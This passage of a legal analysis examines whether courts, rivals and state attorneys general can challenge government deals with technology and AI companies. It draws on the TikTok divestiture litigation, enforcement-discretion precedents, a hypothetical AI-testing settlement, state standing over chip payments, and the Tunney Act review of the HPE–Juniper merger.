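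Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon supply chains shows the difference a formal decision makes. Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that the 2018 supply chain law gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit after officials notify it of an exclusion. Anthropic lost, but the judges did decide whether the exclusion was lawful.

A regulation that made the pledge a condition of federal contracts would be even easier to challenge. As in *Abbott*, companies would have to change their practices or lose business, so they could probably sue before any of them lost a contract.

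These changes would mainly help companies that stayed out of the deal, as Microsoft did. Someone who thinks the pledge is too weak would have a better action to challenge if an agency rewarded the signatories, for example by treating a completed audit as proof that a company had obeyed a safety law. *Hawkes* suggests that such protection would have legal consequences. The challenger would still need an injury of their own.

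### The TikTok law and five extensions

These limits are at issue in *Tan v. Trump*, a pending D.C. Circuit case about the sale of TikTok's American business. The regulated company accepted the sale, and the President approved it.

In April 2024 Congress made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business in a "qualified divestiture". For a sale to qualify, the President had to determine that no foreign adversary would still control the app and that the sale ruled out any "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see. TikTok challenged the law on free speech grounds and lost at the Supreme Court in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

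The TikTok ban was due to start on 19 January 2025. The President could postpone it once, by up to 90 days, if he certified to Congress, among other things, that there were binding agreements for a sale. Trump instead issued five orders delaying enforcement. The fifth, *Saving TikTok While Protecting National Security* (White House, 2025), lists the earlier four.

| Order signed | Enforcement delayed until |
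|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 5 April 2025 |
| 4 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 |
| 19 June 2025 | 17 September 2025 |
| 16 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| 25 September 2025 | 23 January 2026 |

The fifth order also endorsed an outline of a sale, which Trump determined would be a qualified divestiture "once its implementation agreements are executed". On 22 January 2026 a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, announced that the deal was done. The software company Oracle, the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the law's 20 percent limit, as CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban* notes. Trump celebrated the deal's "very dramatic, final, and beautiful conclusion" on social media.

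### Who sued, and why

Two software engineers in California filed the case on 5 March 2026. Zhaocheng Anthony Tan owns shares in Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, and Garrett Reid owns shares in Meta, the parent company of Instagram. Their lawyers work for the Public Integrity Project, a new anti-corruption organisation run by former Justice Department lawyer Brendan Ballou, according to Johnson (2026), *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets*. A former ByteDance employee, using the name John Doe, joined them in April.

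Ballou (2026) argues in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition* that the TikTok sale broke the law on its face. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses it to the new company. ByteDance subsidiaries run the new company's advertising and online shopping, and Shou Chew, who heads TikTok's global business, sits on its board. The petition also alleges that ByteDance staff still receive aggregated data about American users.

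The buyers paid $14 billion. Ballou says the White House had turned away a $20 billion bid, designed to comply with the law, from a group led by the businessman Frank McCourt. The petition contrasts McCourt's group with the winning investors, several of whom had donated to Trump's political projects or done business with his family's companies.

The petitioners ask the court to declare the extensions and the sale unlawful and to order the Attorney General to investigate. They bring their APA claim only against the Attorney General, which avoids the problem in *Franklin*. Their claim against Trump is that he acted ultra vires.

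The TikTok law may also give challengers a way around *Franklin*. It allows petitions against "any action, finding, or determination" made under it. The President makes the most important determinations, so Congress could hardly have meant to exclude all of his. But the same section requires challengers to file within 90 days.

### The government's motion to dismiss

The government asked the court to dismiss the case on 21 May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump* (2026) summarises the government's arguments and the petitioners' replies.

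Its first argument is that the last action a court could review was Trump's order of 25 September 2025, so the time limit expired on 24 December and the petitioners filed ten weeks late. They reply that the last reviewable action was Trump's approval of the finished deal on 22 January, 42 days before they filed, which would put them well within the limit.

The government is probably right about the extensions, since Trump signed the last of them 161 days before the petitioners sued. The sale is a closer question. The law refers to a "determination", and Trump made one in his September order. The House Republican Policy Committee also read the order as finding that the planned structure was a qualified divestiture. But the determination depended on agreements that did not yet exist, and Ballou says the order did not name the buyers. The petitioners also allege that the January deal broke several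 promises in the September outline, including one that the new company would control the algorithm.

The petitioners have to show that the government itself did something in January that a court can review. If private companies only completed a sale that Trump had already approved, his social media post may not count as a new determination. The petitioners also claim that the Attorney General is still failing to investigate. That claim avoids the timing problem because a continuing failure has no obvious date, but it faces the objection that the government has discretion over enforcement, even though the law says the Attorney General "shall" investigate.

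The government also argues that the petitioners lack standing because shareholders cannot sue over losses that belong to the company, much as in the AIG case. The petitioners answer that courts have allowed shareholder suits under the APA on public policy grounds. Alphabet and Meta would be more natural plaintiffs because they compete with TikTok, but Alphabet has a strong reason not to sue. Google's app store carries TikTok, so Alphabet could face penalties of up to $5,000 per user if the government enforced the law.

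The government also calls the financial harm speculative. The petition relies on share price movements, which are small. Alphabet's shares fell 0.7 percent when news of the completed sale broke, a drop that could easily have had other causes. Meta's shares fell 1.5 percent on the day of the September order. That drop may hurt the petitioners' case more than it helps, because it suggests that Reid had already suffered his loss and could have sued then.

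Doe lost his job, which is a much more concrete injury. The government blames a third party's independent decision. Doe says ByteDance put him under a manager abroad to make the two businesses look separate, then laid him off, and that he would have kept his job if the separation had been real. This is plausible, but the court would have to work out how ByteDance would have organised its staff under a different deal. An investigation by the Attorney General also wouldn't give him his job back.

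Reid's best argument may be that he uses TikTok. He says ByteDance can see his personal data, and preventing that was one of the law's main purposes. The court could find the injury too uncertain, since the petition's specific allegations concern aggregated data. It might also say that he could delete the app. Still, his claim doesn't depend on anyone's share price, and enforcing the law could stop the harm.

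### What the court has done so far

On 29 April the D.C. Circuit (2026) let Doe join under a pseudonym but declined to speed up the case. It said the petitioners could ask again after it had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

On 20 July Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson and Robert Wilkins referred the government's motion to the panel that will hear the merits (whether the government broke the law). Appeals courts often do this when an objection is too difficult or too closely tied to the rest of the case to settle first. The referral let the case continue without rejecting any of the government's arguments. It also delayed the ruling on the motion, which the petitioners must wait for before they ask again for a faster schedule.

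Both sides filed a joint proposal on 19 August for how the case should proceed. Two days later the court's clerk gave the government until 20 October to file an index of the documents behind its decisions. Such an index could be valuable because the deal was negotiated in private. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated on 16 November, does not list one. Its latest entry, for 6 November, reads only "Order Filed (CLERK)". Clerks' orders usually deal with scheduling, so this one probably set dates for written arguments. The case was still open, and the court had not ruled on the motion to dismiss or on the legality of the sale.

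### How a deal in stages can avoid review

Suppose the park agency announces in September that the café may play music until three once the paperwork is complete. The neighbour sues in October, and the judge tells her to wait because there is no music yet and may never be any. The paperwork is finished in January and the music starts. She sues again, and the agency replies that it made its decision in September and her 90 days to sue ran out at Christmas.

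The TikTok petitioners could face the same problem. On 20 January 2026, almost four weeks after the government says their time to sue ran out, the Justice Department told a court in a separate case that a federal committee and the investors "are working towards entering into the contemplated agreement", according to MLex's *US DOJ asks court for continued abeyance in TikTok suit against CFIUS* (2026). Anyone who sued in November would have been challenging a sale with no signed contracts.

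The extensions were hard to challenge for a different reason: none lasted more than 120 days, so a court would have struggled to rule on any of them while it was still in force. Trump replaced each of the first four by the day it ran out, and the new company announced the sale a day before the fifth expired. Judges can make an exception for disputes that keep recurring but end too quickly for a court to decide, though somebody still has to sue within the time limit.

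The D.C. Circuit addressed this problem in *Eagle-Picher Industries v. EPA* (1985), a dispute over hazardous waste sites that also involved a 90-day limit. The court warned challengers to file on time if they had any doubt about whether their case was ripe. It said it would be reluctant to hear a late challenge unless the claim had clearly been unripe during the 90 days or later events had essentially created a new claim. A challenge to the January sale has a reasonable chance of meeting that standard, because the final terms allegedly differed from the outline.

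Most AI deals do not come with such a short deadline:

| Type of challenge | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Suit under the APA | Six years from the plaintiff's injury |
| Suit over the chip duty in the trade court | Two years from when the claim arises |
| Petition under the TikTok law | 90 days from the action, finding or determination |
| Petition under the 2018 supply chain law | 60 days from notice to the company |
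| Protest over the terms of a proposed federal contract | Before bidding closes |

The six-year period starts only when the plaintiff is injured, so some plaintiffs can sue more than six years after the government acts. The Supreme Court held this in *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), when it let a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenge a 2011 rule on debit card fees. Someone who wants to challenge the Joint Commitment or the testing framework is therefore at greater risk of suing too early than too late. Where a statute sets a short limit, the safest course is to file soon after the first official decision, ask the court to put the case on hold, and file again when the deal closes.

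## Can a court review a decision to go easy on a firm?

Courts usually cannot review an agency's decision to go easy on a firm. Even an outsider with a clear injury who sues on time will often lose, because courts presume that officials may choose which violations to pursue. This freedom, called enforcement discretion, also covers many deals in which an agency promises not to sue a company in return for money or cooperation. An AI deal could fall under an exception, but judges have read the exceptions narrowly.

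### The lethal injection case

Prisoners facing execution in Oklahoma and Texas asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop those states from using certain drugs for lethal injections. The agency had approved the drugs for medical use but not for executions, and the prisoners feared that untrained staff would give them a slow and painful death. The FDA refused to act. It doubted that it had authority over executions, and said that even if it did, it would step in only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

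The D.C. Circuit found this irrational, partly because the FDA did regulate the drugs used to put animals to sleep. The Supreme Court reversed in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). The APA bars review of decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", and Justice William Rehnquist's opinion presumed that a refusal to enforce is such a decision. An agency has to weigh its chances of winning and whether its staff would be better used on another case, and judges are badly placed to weigh these things. Rehnquist also thought that an agency that does nothing is not coercing anyone, and he compared its choice to a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges.

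The presumption can be overcome. The Court recognised one exception and suggested two more without deciding on them:

- Congress can tell an agency when it must act. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a union member complained about a union election. The law required the Labor Secretary to investigate and, on finding probable cause, to sue, so a court could review the Secretary's refusal.
- An agency might adopt a general policy "so extreme as to amount to an abdication" of its duties. The Court cited *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which federal officials had kept funding segregated schools.
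- An agency might refuse to act solely because it wrongly believes that it has no power to.

Justice William Brennan joined the opinion but added other situations in which he thought courts could still review a refusal to enforce, such as when an agency drops a case in return for a bribe. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption against review. He would have let courts review refusals to enforce and uphold them when the agency had an honest reason, such as limited resources.

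The word "solely" limits the third exception considerably. The Federal Election Commission gave legal reasons for dropping a campaign finance complaint against a group called New Models, and also invoked its discretion. A D.C. Circuit panel held in 2021 that invoking discretion put the whole decision beyond review, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Divided D.C. Circuit Reaffirms F.E.C.'s Enforcement Discretion*. The full court declined to rehear the case. In a dissent quoted by the Election Law Blog, Judge Patricia Millett objected that an agency could now protect a legal ruling from review by "tacking a fleeting reference to prosecutorial discretion" onto the end.

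In October 2024 the court threw out a panel ruling against another campaign finance group and agreed to rehear that case with all its active judges, according to the FEC. Sullivan (2025) reported that at the argument in February 2025, several judges were sceptical of the earlier decisions, while others questioned whether the group had standing.

### Standing to demand enforcement

In 2021 the Department of Homeland Security told immigration officers to prioritize arresting suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently entered the country unlawfully. Texas and Louisiana sued, citing statutes under which the department "shall" arrest a wider group. A trial judge found that the policy cost the states money, for example on prisons and health care.

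Eight justices nevertheless agreed in *United States v. Texas* (2023) that the states lacked standing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, accepted that a financial loss is an injury. But he relied on *Linda R. S. v. Richard D.* (1973), which held that a person has no legally recognised interest in making the government prosecute somebody else. The other three found no standing because they thought another statute prevented lower courts from ordering the arrests. Justice Samuel Alito dissented because he thought the word "shall" left officials no choice, as Lawfare explains.

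The decision weakens the first exception in *Chaney*, because a law that orders officials to act may not be enough to let an outsider enforce it. Kavanaugh suggested that Congress would also need to specify who can sue and authorise courts to order more arrests or prosecutions, and he left open whether even that would be enough. The TikTok petitioners are in a somewhat better position because their statute provides for petitions to a court.

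It is unclear how far *Texas* applies to civil fines, which are the more likely penalty for an AI company. Kavanaugh confined his opinion to arrests and prosecutions. Justice Neil Gorsuch found that limit hard to understand, since the President's discretion extends to every federal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits States' Ability to Challenge Immigration Enforcement Policies* predicted that the ruling would also affect state challenges to enforcement policies outside immigration.

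Kavanaugh said the result might differ if the executive had completely abandoned a law, or if a policy combined non-enforcement with a legal benefit such as permission to work. He also stressed that a policy may be illegal even if no court can review it, and pointed to Congress's control over spending and appointments as another check.

### From dropping a case to settling one

An agency that makes a deal binds itself and gets something in return, which an agency that merely declines to act does not. The D.C. Circuit decided in *Schering Corp. v. Heckler* (1985), nine months after the lethal injection ruling, that this difference did not matter. Schering sold an approved drug for preventing disease in baby chicks. A competitor, Tri-Bio, began selling a similar drug without approval. The FDA had some of it seized and destroyed, and Tri-Bio sued for a ruling that it needed no approval.

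Tri-Bio and the FDA settled in June 1984. Tri-Bio agreed to ask the FDA itself to decide whether the drug needed approval, and the FDA promised not to sue over the lack of approval for at least 18 months. Schering complained that this amounted to approving its rival's product without the required procedure. The court replied that the FDA had only postponed its decision, and dismissed the case. Schering had a good claim to standing as a competitor, but it still lost because the court treated the deal as enforcement discretion. The judges added that they were not ruling out review of every settlement.

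*New York State Department of Law v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) was a dispute over how much a settlement had recovered. Auditors at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that two telephone companies owned by NYNEX had overpaid a sister company for supplies between 1984 and 1988 and passed the cost on to customers. In February 1990 the FCC ordered the companies to explain why they should not remove $32.6 million from the value of the equipment on their books, make a one-time cut of $35.5 million in the revenue they could seek from interstate services, and pay $1.4 million in penalties.

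Eight months later the companies accepted almost all of this, but paid the penalties as "voluntary contributions" to the Treasury. The FCC called the settlement a consent decree even though no court had entered it. New York State objected that the FCC had measured the overcharges in only one of two possible ways and so recovered too little. The court said the agency "had two arrows in its quiver and chose to draw only one", and judges should not review that choice. The court also let the FCC negotiate in private without inviting public comment.

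That settlement is easy to defend because the FCC got nearly everything it had demanded, but the court's reasoning would also protect a much weaker one. The court distinguished a 1990 case in which the FCC had taken evidence on a telephone tariff and then issued a formal decision that ignored the question it had set out to investigate. Courts can review a formal legal decision like that one, so an agency faces less risk of review if it settles early, before deciding whether the company broke the law.

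### The livestock agreements

The closest precedent for an industry-wide AI deal concerns air pollution from farms that house large numbers of pigs, poultry or dairy cows. These farms give off ammonia, hydrogen sulphide and dust. Three federal statutes require permits or reports when emissions exceed certain amounts, but there was no reliable way to measure what a particular farm emitted. In January 2005 the EPA offered farms a standard agreement.

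Farms that signed did not admit to any violation. Each paid a penalty of $200 to $1,000, depending on how many animals it had, and a company with many farms paid no more than $10,000 to $100,000 in total. Each farm also contributed about $2,500 to a two-year national study of emissions and agreed to let researchers take measurements on its land. A farm paying the highest penalty therefore owed about $3,500, roughly a ninth of the $32,500 maximum for one day of a single violation. Industry associations mostly paid the study contributions for their members.

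In return, the EPA promised not to sue over certain past and continuing violations while it did the study and developed methods for estimating emissions. Farms then had 120 days to begin complying, for instance by applying for a permit. The EPA approved 2,568 agreements covering about 13,908 farms. It expected the farms to comply within about four years, but a 2017 audit found that the agency still had no reliable methods for estimating emissions.

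Community and environmental groups sued. Some of their members lived near the farms and blamed them for foul smells, swarms of flies, and breathing and heart problems. In *Association of Irritated Residents v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case by two votes to one without deciding whether the groups had standing.

Judge David Sentelle wrote the majority opinion, which Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, joined. The EPA "may" seek penalties under all three statutes, so Congress had not told it when to act. Sentelle saw the agreements as settlements like the one in *Schering*, with the agency postponing enforcement until it knew whether the law applied. He thought it did not matter that the EPA had not filed any lawsuits, because agencies often settle before going to court. He also thought the EPA had not abandoned the statutes, since the purpose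 of the agreements was to bring farms into compliance.

The groups mainly argued that the EPA had made a rule and called it a settlement. An agency normally has to propose a rule publicly and consider comments before adopting it, and courts can review the result. The EPA had asked for comments, but the groups said this had not given them a meaningful chance to influence the terms.

Sentelle answered that the agreements did not change what the law required. A farm that broke its promises lost its protection, and the EPA could still sue farms that had not signed. He contrasted *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), in which the FDA had announced how contaminated food could be before it would take merchants to court. That announcement was a rule because it limited the agency's discretion in every case. He also distinguished a 2005 case in which the Army Corps of Engineers had issued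 nationwide permits that let people discharge material into waterways without the individual permits they otherwise needed.

Judge Judith Rogers dissented. She pointed out that the EPA was collecting penalties from farms without first finding that any had broken the law, although the statutes tied penalties to violations. She argued that this was a use of coercive power, so one of the main reasons for the presumption in *Chaney* was weaker here. The EPA could instead have ordered farms to monitor their own emissions. Rogers concluded that Congress had not authorised the agency to let an industry "buy its way out of compliance with the statutes".

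Rogers also had a good argument that these were not ordinary settlements. The offer would take effect only if a "sufficient" number of farms accepted it, and by the dissent's figures about 92 percent did. An agency that settles with one company over evidence against that company does not need thousands of others to sign the same form. Sentelle's best answer was that every settlement limits an agency's freedom to sue whoever signs it, so treating that limit as a rule would endanger nearly all settlements. Rogers's argument seems stronger, because a court could distinguish a negotiated settlement from a standard offer to an entire industry. But the full D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, according to *DC Circuit Upholds EPA Consent Agreements With America's Farms*, an account by Crowell & Moring, the law firm that represented the pork producers.

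### An AI version of the livestock deal

Suppose Congress requires AI developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Under the law, the Commerce Department "may" fine a company up to $1 million a day for failing to do so. Experts disagree about how to run the tests, so the department offers every developer the same contract. Each company that signs pays $50,000, hires an outside auditor and shares the findings. In return, the department promises not to fine it for missing or inadequate tests until six months after the department publishes a standard method, which it expects to do in two years. Nine of the ten largest developers sign. Criminals then use an untested model from one of them to steal a hospital's records, and the hospital sues the department.

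Even if the hospital had standing, it would probably lose under Sentelle's reasoning, because the law leaves fines to the department's discretion, the promise is temporary, and the audits are meant to lead to compliance. On Rogers's view, the department would have to show what evidence it had against each company before it took the $50,000. Without such evidence, the contract would be a rule the department had adopted without following the proper procedure.

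A few changes to the facts would help the hospital:

- The department announces that it will treat any audited company as having obeyed the testing law, whether or not the company signed a contract. This is probably the hospital's best case. The department would be deciding what the law requires for the whole industry, which looks much more like a rule.
- Congress writes that the department "shall" fine any developer it finds in breach and lets people harmed by an untested model sue if it doesn't. The first part addresses the presumption against review, and the second addresses the standing problem in *Texas*.
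- The department explains that it signed only because it believes the law doesn't cover models that anyone can download. A court might then review that legal view. If the department also mentioned its limited staff, it could try to rely on the campaign finance decisions.
- The contract has no end date, the department never starts work on a testing method, and it fines nobody for years. The hospital could argue that the department has abandoned the law, although the livestock case shows that covering most of an industry is not enough by itself.
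- Companies that sign also receive a legal benefit that they could not otherwise get, such as permission to sell a restricted product. The hospital could challenge the benefit as something more than a decision not to sue.

A less binding promise would not help the hospital. The D.C. Circuit (2026) held in February that a memorandum between agencies about sharing taxpayers' addresses was a nonbinding policy statement, and so probably not a final agency action. An AI deal can therefore be unreviewable because it binds nobody, like the Joint Commitment, or because it binds the agency only towards the companies that signed. The hospital needs evidence that officials are applying a fixed policy to everyone.

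### Should judges stay out?

No agency can pursue every violation, and a company has less reason to settle if its neighbours or competitors can reopen the agreement. Judge Patricia Wald warned in the FCC case that forcing agencies to use every available theory would discourage many worthwhile cases. Judge Neomi Rao, who supported the decision not to rehear the New Models case, made the constitutional argument in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC* that courts cannot review enforcement choices that belong to the executive. The practical case for discretion is particularly strong for AI testing while the methods are immature. Fining a developer for failing a test that nobody can define would achieve little, but an agreement might produce the data needed to define it.

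The opposing argument is that an agency can use a contract to replace the law Congress passed. In the example, Congress told developers to test their models or risk a fine of $1 million a day. Under the contract, they can skip the tests by paying $50,000 and the cost of an auditor. This adds to the imbalance Sunstein criticised in the standing rules. A company can challenge a fine, but the people the law protects usually can't challenge a promise not to impose one, so officials who want to avoid lawsuits have a reason to be lenient.

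Under Marshall's approach, a judge could require an honest explanation without choosing the agency's priorities. The EPA might well have passed this test, because its uncertainty about emissions was real, but it would have had to explain why penalties of a few hundred dollars were enough. Even light review takes time, and opponents could use it to hold up a good agreement. The delay seems acceptable when an agency offers standard terms to a whole industry, but it is harder to justify when the agency settles with one company over past conduct. Congress can decide for itself whether courts should review such agreements, as it did when it required judges to approve the government's antitrust settlements.

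A promise not to sue also has limits that don't depend on judicial review. A rival of NYNEX feared that the FCC's settlement would stop others from complaining about the same overcharges. The FCC assured the D.C. Circuit that it would not, and that customers could still recover losses the settlement hadn't covered. Similarly, if the Commerce Department promised not to fine an AI developer, that promise alone would not stop a state or an injured person from suing the developer under another law.

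## What can state attorneys general do?

A state attorney general, the chief lawyer of a state government, can usually do more about an AI company than about the federal officials who made a deal with it. Voters elect most attorneys general, so they don't answer to the President, and they have investigators and subpoena powers that few private plaintiffs can match. But to sue the federal government, they need to show that the state itself suffered a loss, and few AI deals need a judge's approval, which would give them a chance to object. Their power to sue the company under state law depends much less on what federal officials agreed to, although Congress could take away some of that power.

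### A state needs an injury of its own

A state can't sue the federal government simply to protect its residents. Massachusetts tried this over federal grants for the health of mothers and babies. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. Mellon* (1923) that the federal government represents citizens in matters of federal law, so a state can't go to court to shield them from that law.

Massachusetts did better with a claim about its own land. In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and twelve states sued. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were submerging coast that the state owned. Rules for new American cars would slow warming only slightly, but the majority thought a small reduction in risk was enough. Justice John Paul Stevens added that states deserve "special solicitude"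 when they sue, because they have given up powers such as negotiating with other countries over emissions.

Later justices have given that phrase little weight. The majority in the 2023 immigration case *United States v. Texas* said the EPA decision did not control because it involved a statute that let people challenge a refusal to make rules, and Justice Neil Gorsuch advised lower courts not to use the idea of special treatment. A state that thinks the Joint Commitment is too weak would also face the problem that no federal statute requires an agency to set safety standards for AI models, whereas the Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate dangerous car pollution.

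States have had more success suing over direct financial losses. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), six states challenged a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt. Missouri had created a non-profit body, MOHELA, that managed student loans for the federal government and stood to lose about $44 million a year in fees. MOHELA did not sue, but the Supreme Court let Missouri do so because harm to a body that the state had created and controlled was harm to the state. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that MOHELA was a separate legal entity that could have sued for itself.

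The decision gives a state a way to sue when the injured party won't, provided that party belongs to the state. If federal officials cut a public university's AI research budget to extract a deal, the state could try to sue over the lost money even if the university did not want to. The decision would not help a state pension fund that owned Intel shares. The fund's complaint would be that Intel sold new shares too cheaply, and under the AIG ruling that claim belongs to Intel.

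### The trade court keeps Washington and dismisses 23 others

A 2026 case tested how directly a state must pay a tariff to sue over it. On 20 February, the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs. Hours later, he imposed a 10 percent duty on most imports under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary surcharge to deal with "balance-of-payments deficits". Twenty-four states sued on 5 March, and two small businesses filed their own case four days later.

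On 7 May 2026, in *State of Oregon v. United States*, two of the three judges at the Court of International Trade found the duty unlawful, but they granted relief to only one state, Washington. The University of Washington imports goods directly and pays the duty through its customs broker. It had accepted 130 shipments in 2025 and paid just over $1 million in duties under the earlier tariffs, so it was almost certain to owe the new one. The court cited *Biden v. Nebraska* and treated the university's financial loss as the state's own.

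The other 23 states bought goods from importers and expected to pay higher prices. According to the Carolina Journal's *Court rejects Trump tariffs, dismisses claims from NC and most states*, the judges found that these states relied on what the earlier tariffs had cost them and had not identified "actual indirect harm" from the new duty. The states had sued only nine days after the duty took effect, which gave them little time to collect invoices showing a price rise. The court also limited its order to goods that the successful plaintiffs import themselves, as Greenberg Traurig's *US Tariff Update* explains, so Washington's victory did not extend to Oregon.

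The government appealed, and on 11 June the appeals court suspended the order. The judges in the Federal Circuit's *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2026) thought the government would probably win on the meaning of section 122, and that other importers would file similar suits if the order stayed in force. They did not discuss the standing of the dismissed states. Law360's *Temporary Tariffs Exceeded Trump's Power, Fed. Circ. Told* reports that the two businesses have since urged the court to preserve the lower court's ruling.

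A state could not easily copy Washington State's approach to challenge the duty on AI chips bound for China. The proclamation exempts chips for public bodies, so a state university that imported an H200 for its own laboratory would owe nothing. To challenge the duty, a state would need to have lost money in some other way.

### Lost taxes from the chip payments

A state may be able to sue over lost tax revenue. In the 1980s Oklahoma ordered its coal-fired power stations to burn at least 10 percent Oklahoma coal. Wyoming taxed coal mined in the state, and lost roughly half a million dollars a year when Oklahoma's utilities bought less of it. None of the mining companies sued. In *Wyoming v. Oklahoma* (1992), the Supreme Court allowed Wyoming to sue because it had lost revenue from a specific tax.

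Dong applies this to the payments on chip sales. Nvidia, AMD and Intel all have their headquarters in California, which taxes a company's profits according to how much of its business it does in the state. Most states use a similar formula:

State tax = tax rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

Nvidia has acknowledged that it may be unable to pass the 15 percent payment on to customers. Any part of the payment it absorbs reduces its net income, so California collects less tax.

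The obvious reply is that without the deal there would be no sales to tax. Suppose the city taxes the café's profits. Handing over a tenth of revenue for the late permit reduces those profits, but without the permit the café would close at ten and make no late-night profits. The city seems better off with the deal. Dong's argument that Trump would not have granted the licences without the payments strengthens this reply.

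However, the reply is weaker than it looks for a state that uses the formula. Suppose a hypothetical chipmaker has $200 billion of sales outside China, including $10 billion in California, and a profit of $100 billion. A licence lets it sell another $4 billion of chips in China at the same 50 percent profit margin. The government takes 25 percent of those sales, or $1 billion. California's tax rate is 8.84 percent.

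| | Net income | Sales everywhere | California's share of sales | California tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | $100 billion | $200 billion | 5.0% | $442.0 million |
| Licence without payment | $102 billion | $204 billion | 4.9% | $442.0 million |
| Licence with payment | $101 billion | $204 billion | 4.9% | $437.7 million |

The China sales add to the company's profit but shrink California's share of its total sales, and here the two effects on California's tax cancel out. The payment, however, lowers the company's overall profit margin, on which the tax depends. California therefore loses $4.3 million compared with either a free licence or no licence at all. It would gain from a court ruling even if Trump responded by cancelling the licence, but the Chinese buyers would not.

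The reply works only if the China sales are unusually profitable. In this example, California would come out ahead only if the company's profit on those sales, before the payment, were more than 75 cents on the dollar. That could be true of chips that the company had already built and could sell nowhere else. If a foreign subsidiary made the sales, the payment might not affect California's tax at all, because many multinationals choose a filing method that leaves most foreign subsidiaries out of the state's formula.

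California's harder problem is that its lost revenue comes from a tax on company profits, which almost everything the federal government does can affect. Wyoming taxed the coal that Oklahoma's law displaced, so its loss was more direct. In *Pennsylvania v. Kleppe* (1976), Pennsylvania argued that it could sue over federal disaster loans because a weaker economy reduced its tax receipts, and the D.C. Circuit rejected that argument. The Supreme Court distinguished cases of that kind in *Wyoming*, and warned in *United States v. Texas* that indirect effects on state revenue are a weaker basis for standing.

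California could answer that it can trace its loss to a specific payment by Nvidia. It already holds the company's tax returns, so it would need less evidence from Nvidia than other outsiders would, although tax secrecy rules might restrict how it used the returns. But Nvidia never paid the 15 percent on its H20 chips, so California's claim would have to concern the H200 duty and would belong in the trade court. After the section 122 ruling, California would be wise to wait until it could show an actual drop in Nvidia's tax bill, not just a forecast of one.

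### The Tunney Act

A state may not need to sue the government if the government has to ask a judge to approve its deal. The main law requiring this is the Antitrust Procedures and Penalties Act of 1974, known as the Tunney Act. It applies when the Justice Department sues a company under the antitrust laws and then asks the court to enter a settlement as a consent decree.

Congress passed the act after a scandal. In 1971 the Nixon administration let the conglomerate International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT) keep an insurance company it had bought if it sold some smaller businesses. Critics accused ITT of offering to help pay for the 1972 Republican convention in exchange.

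The act therefore requires the Justice Department to publish the proposed settlement, explain it, describe the alternatives it actually considered, and take public comments for 60 days. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those its lawyers in the case had on their own with the department. The judge then decides whether the settlement is "in the public interest", and may hear witnesses or let outsiders join the case. Congress strengthened the act in 2004, after courts had begun to approve nearly any settlement that did not make a "mockery" of their role.

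States can also refuse to join a federal settlement and continue alone. The federal government and a group of states sued Microsoft in 1998 for illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. In 2001 the Justice Department settled, and nine states accepted the terms. Nine others and the District of Columbia sought stricter terms, but the trial judge gave them little more than the federal settlement contained. Only Massachusetts pursued its appeal to the end, and it lost in *Massachusetts v. Microsoft* (2004). In the same decision, the D.C. Circuit upheld the federal settlement against objections from two trade associations. The case confirmed that a federal settlement does not end a state's lawsuit, but a judge may still decide that the federal terms are sufficient.

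### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

The most thorough recent test of the Tunney Act concerned Hewlett Packard Enterprise's (HPE's) $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, which the companies agreed to in January 2024. The two companies and Cisco, the market leader, accounted for over 70 percent of US sales of wireless networks for large organisations. The Justice Department sued in January 2025 to block the purchase.

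The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) recounts in detail what happened next, and the companies and the government did not seriously dispute this history. HPE hired three well-connected advisers. William Levi had helped pick candidates for senior Justice Department jobs, Mike Davis was a friend of Gail Slater, the head of the department's Antitrust Division, and Arthur Schwartz reportedly had ties to the Vice President. HPE also offered an "Invest in America" plan, unrelated to competition in wireless networks, that included $70 billion of spending in the United States over five years.

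Slater's staff rejected HPE's offers and asked the company to sell Juniper's whole wireless business for large organisations. Roger Alford, one of her deputies, testified that Slater had told him Davis threatened in a phone call to destroy her job if she did not approve the settlement. At a meeting on 5 June 2025, Slater said that she would no longer deal with HPE's lobbyists. HPE then bypassed her and went to Chad Mizelle, the department's chief of staff, who passed the negotiations to another senior official, Stanley Woodward.

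Woodward settled with HPE by 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a business that was aimed mainly at smaller customers and had about 0.1 percent of the market in question. It also agreed to auction a licence for the AI software code that Juniper uses to find faults in networks. HPE wrote the first draft of the government's public statement explaining the settlement, and officials changed little of it. In July the department fired Alford and William Rinner, who had led merger enforcement, for what it called insubordination. Slater resigned the following February.

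### How the states got in

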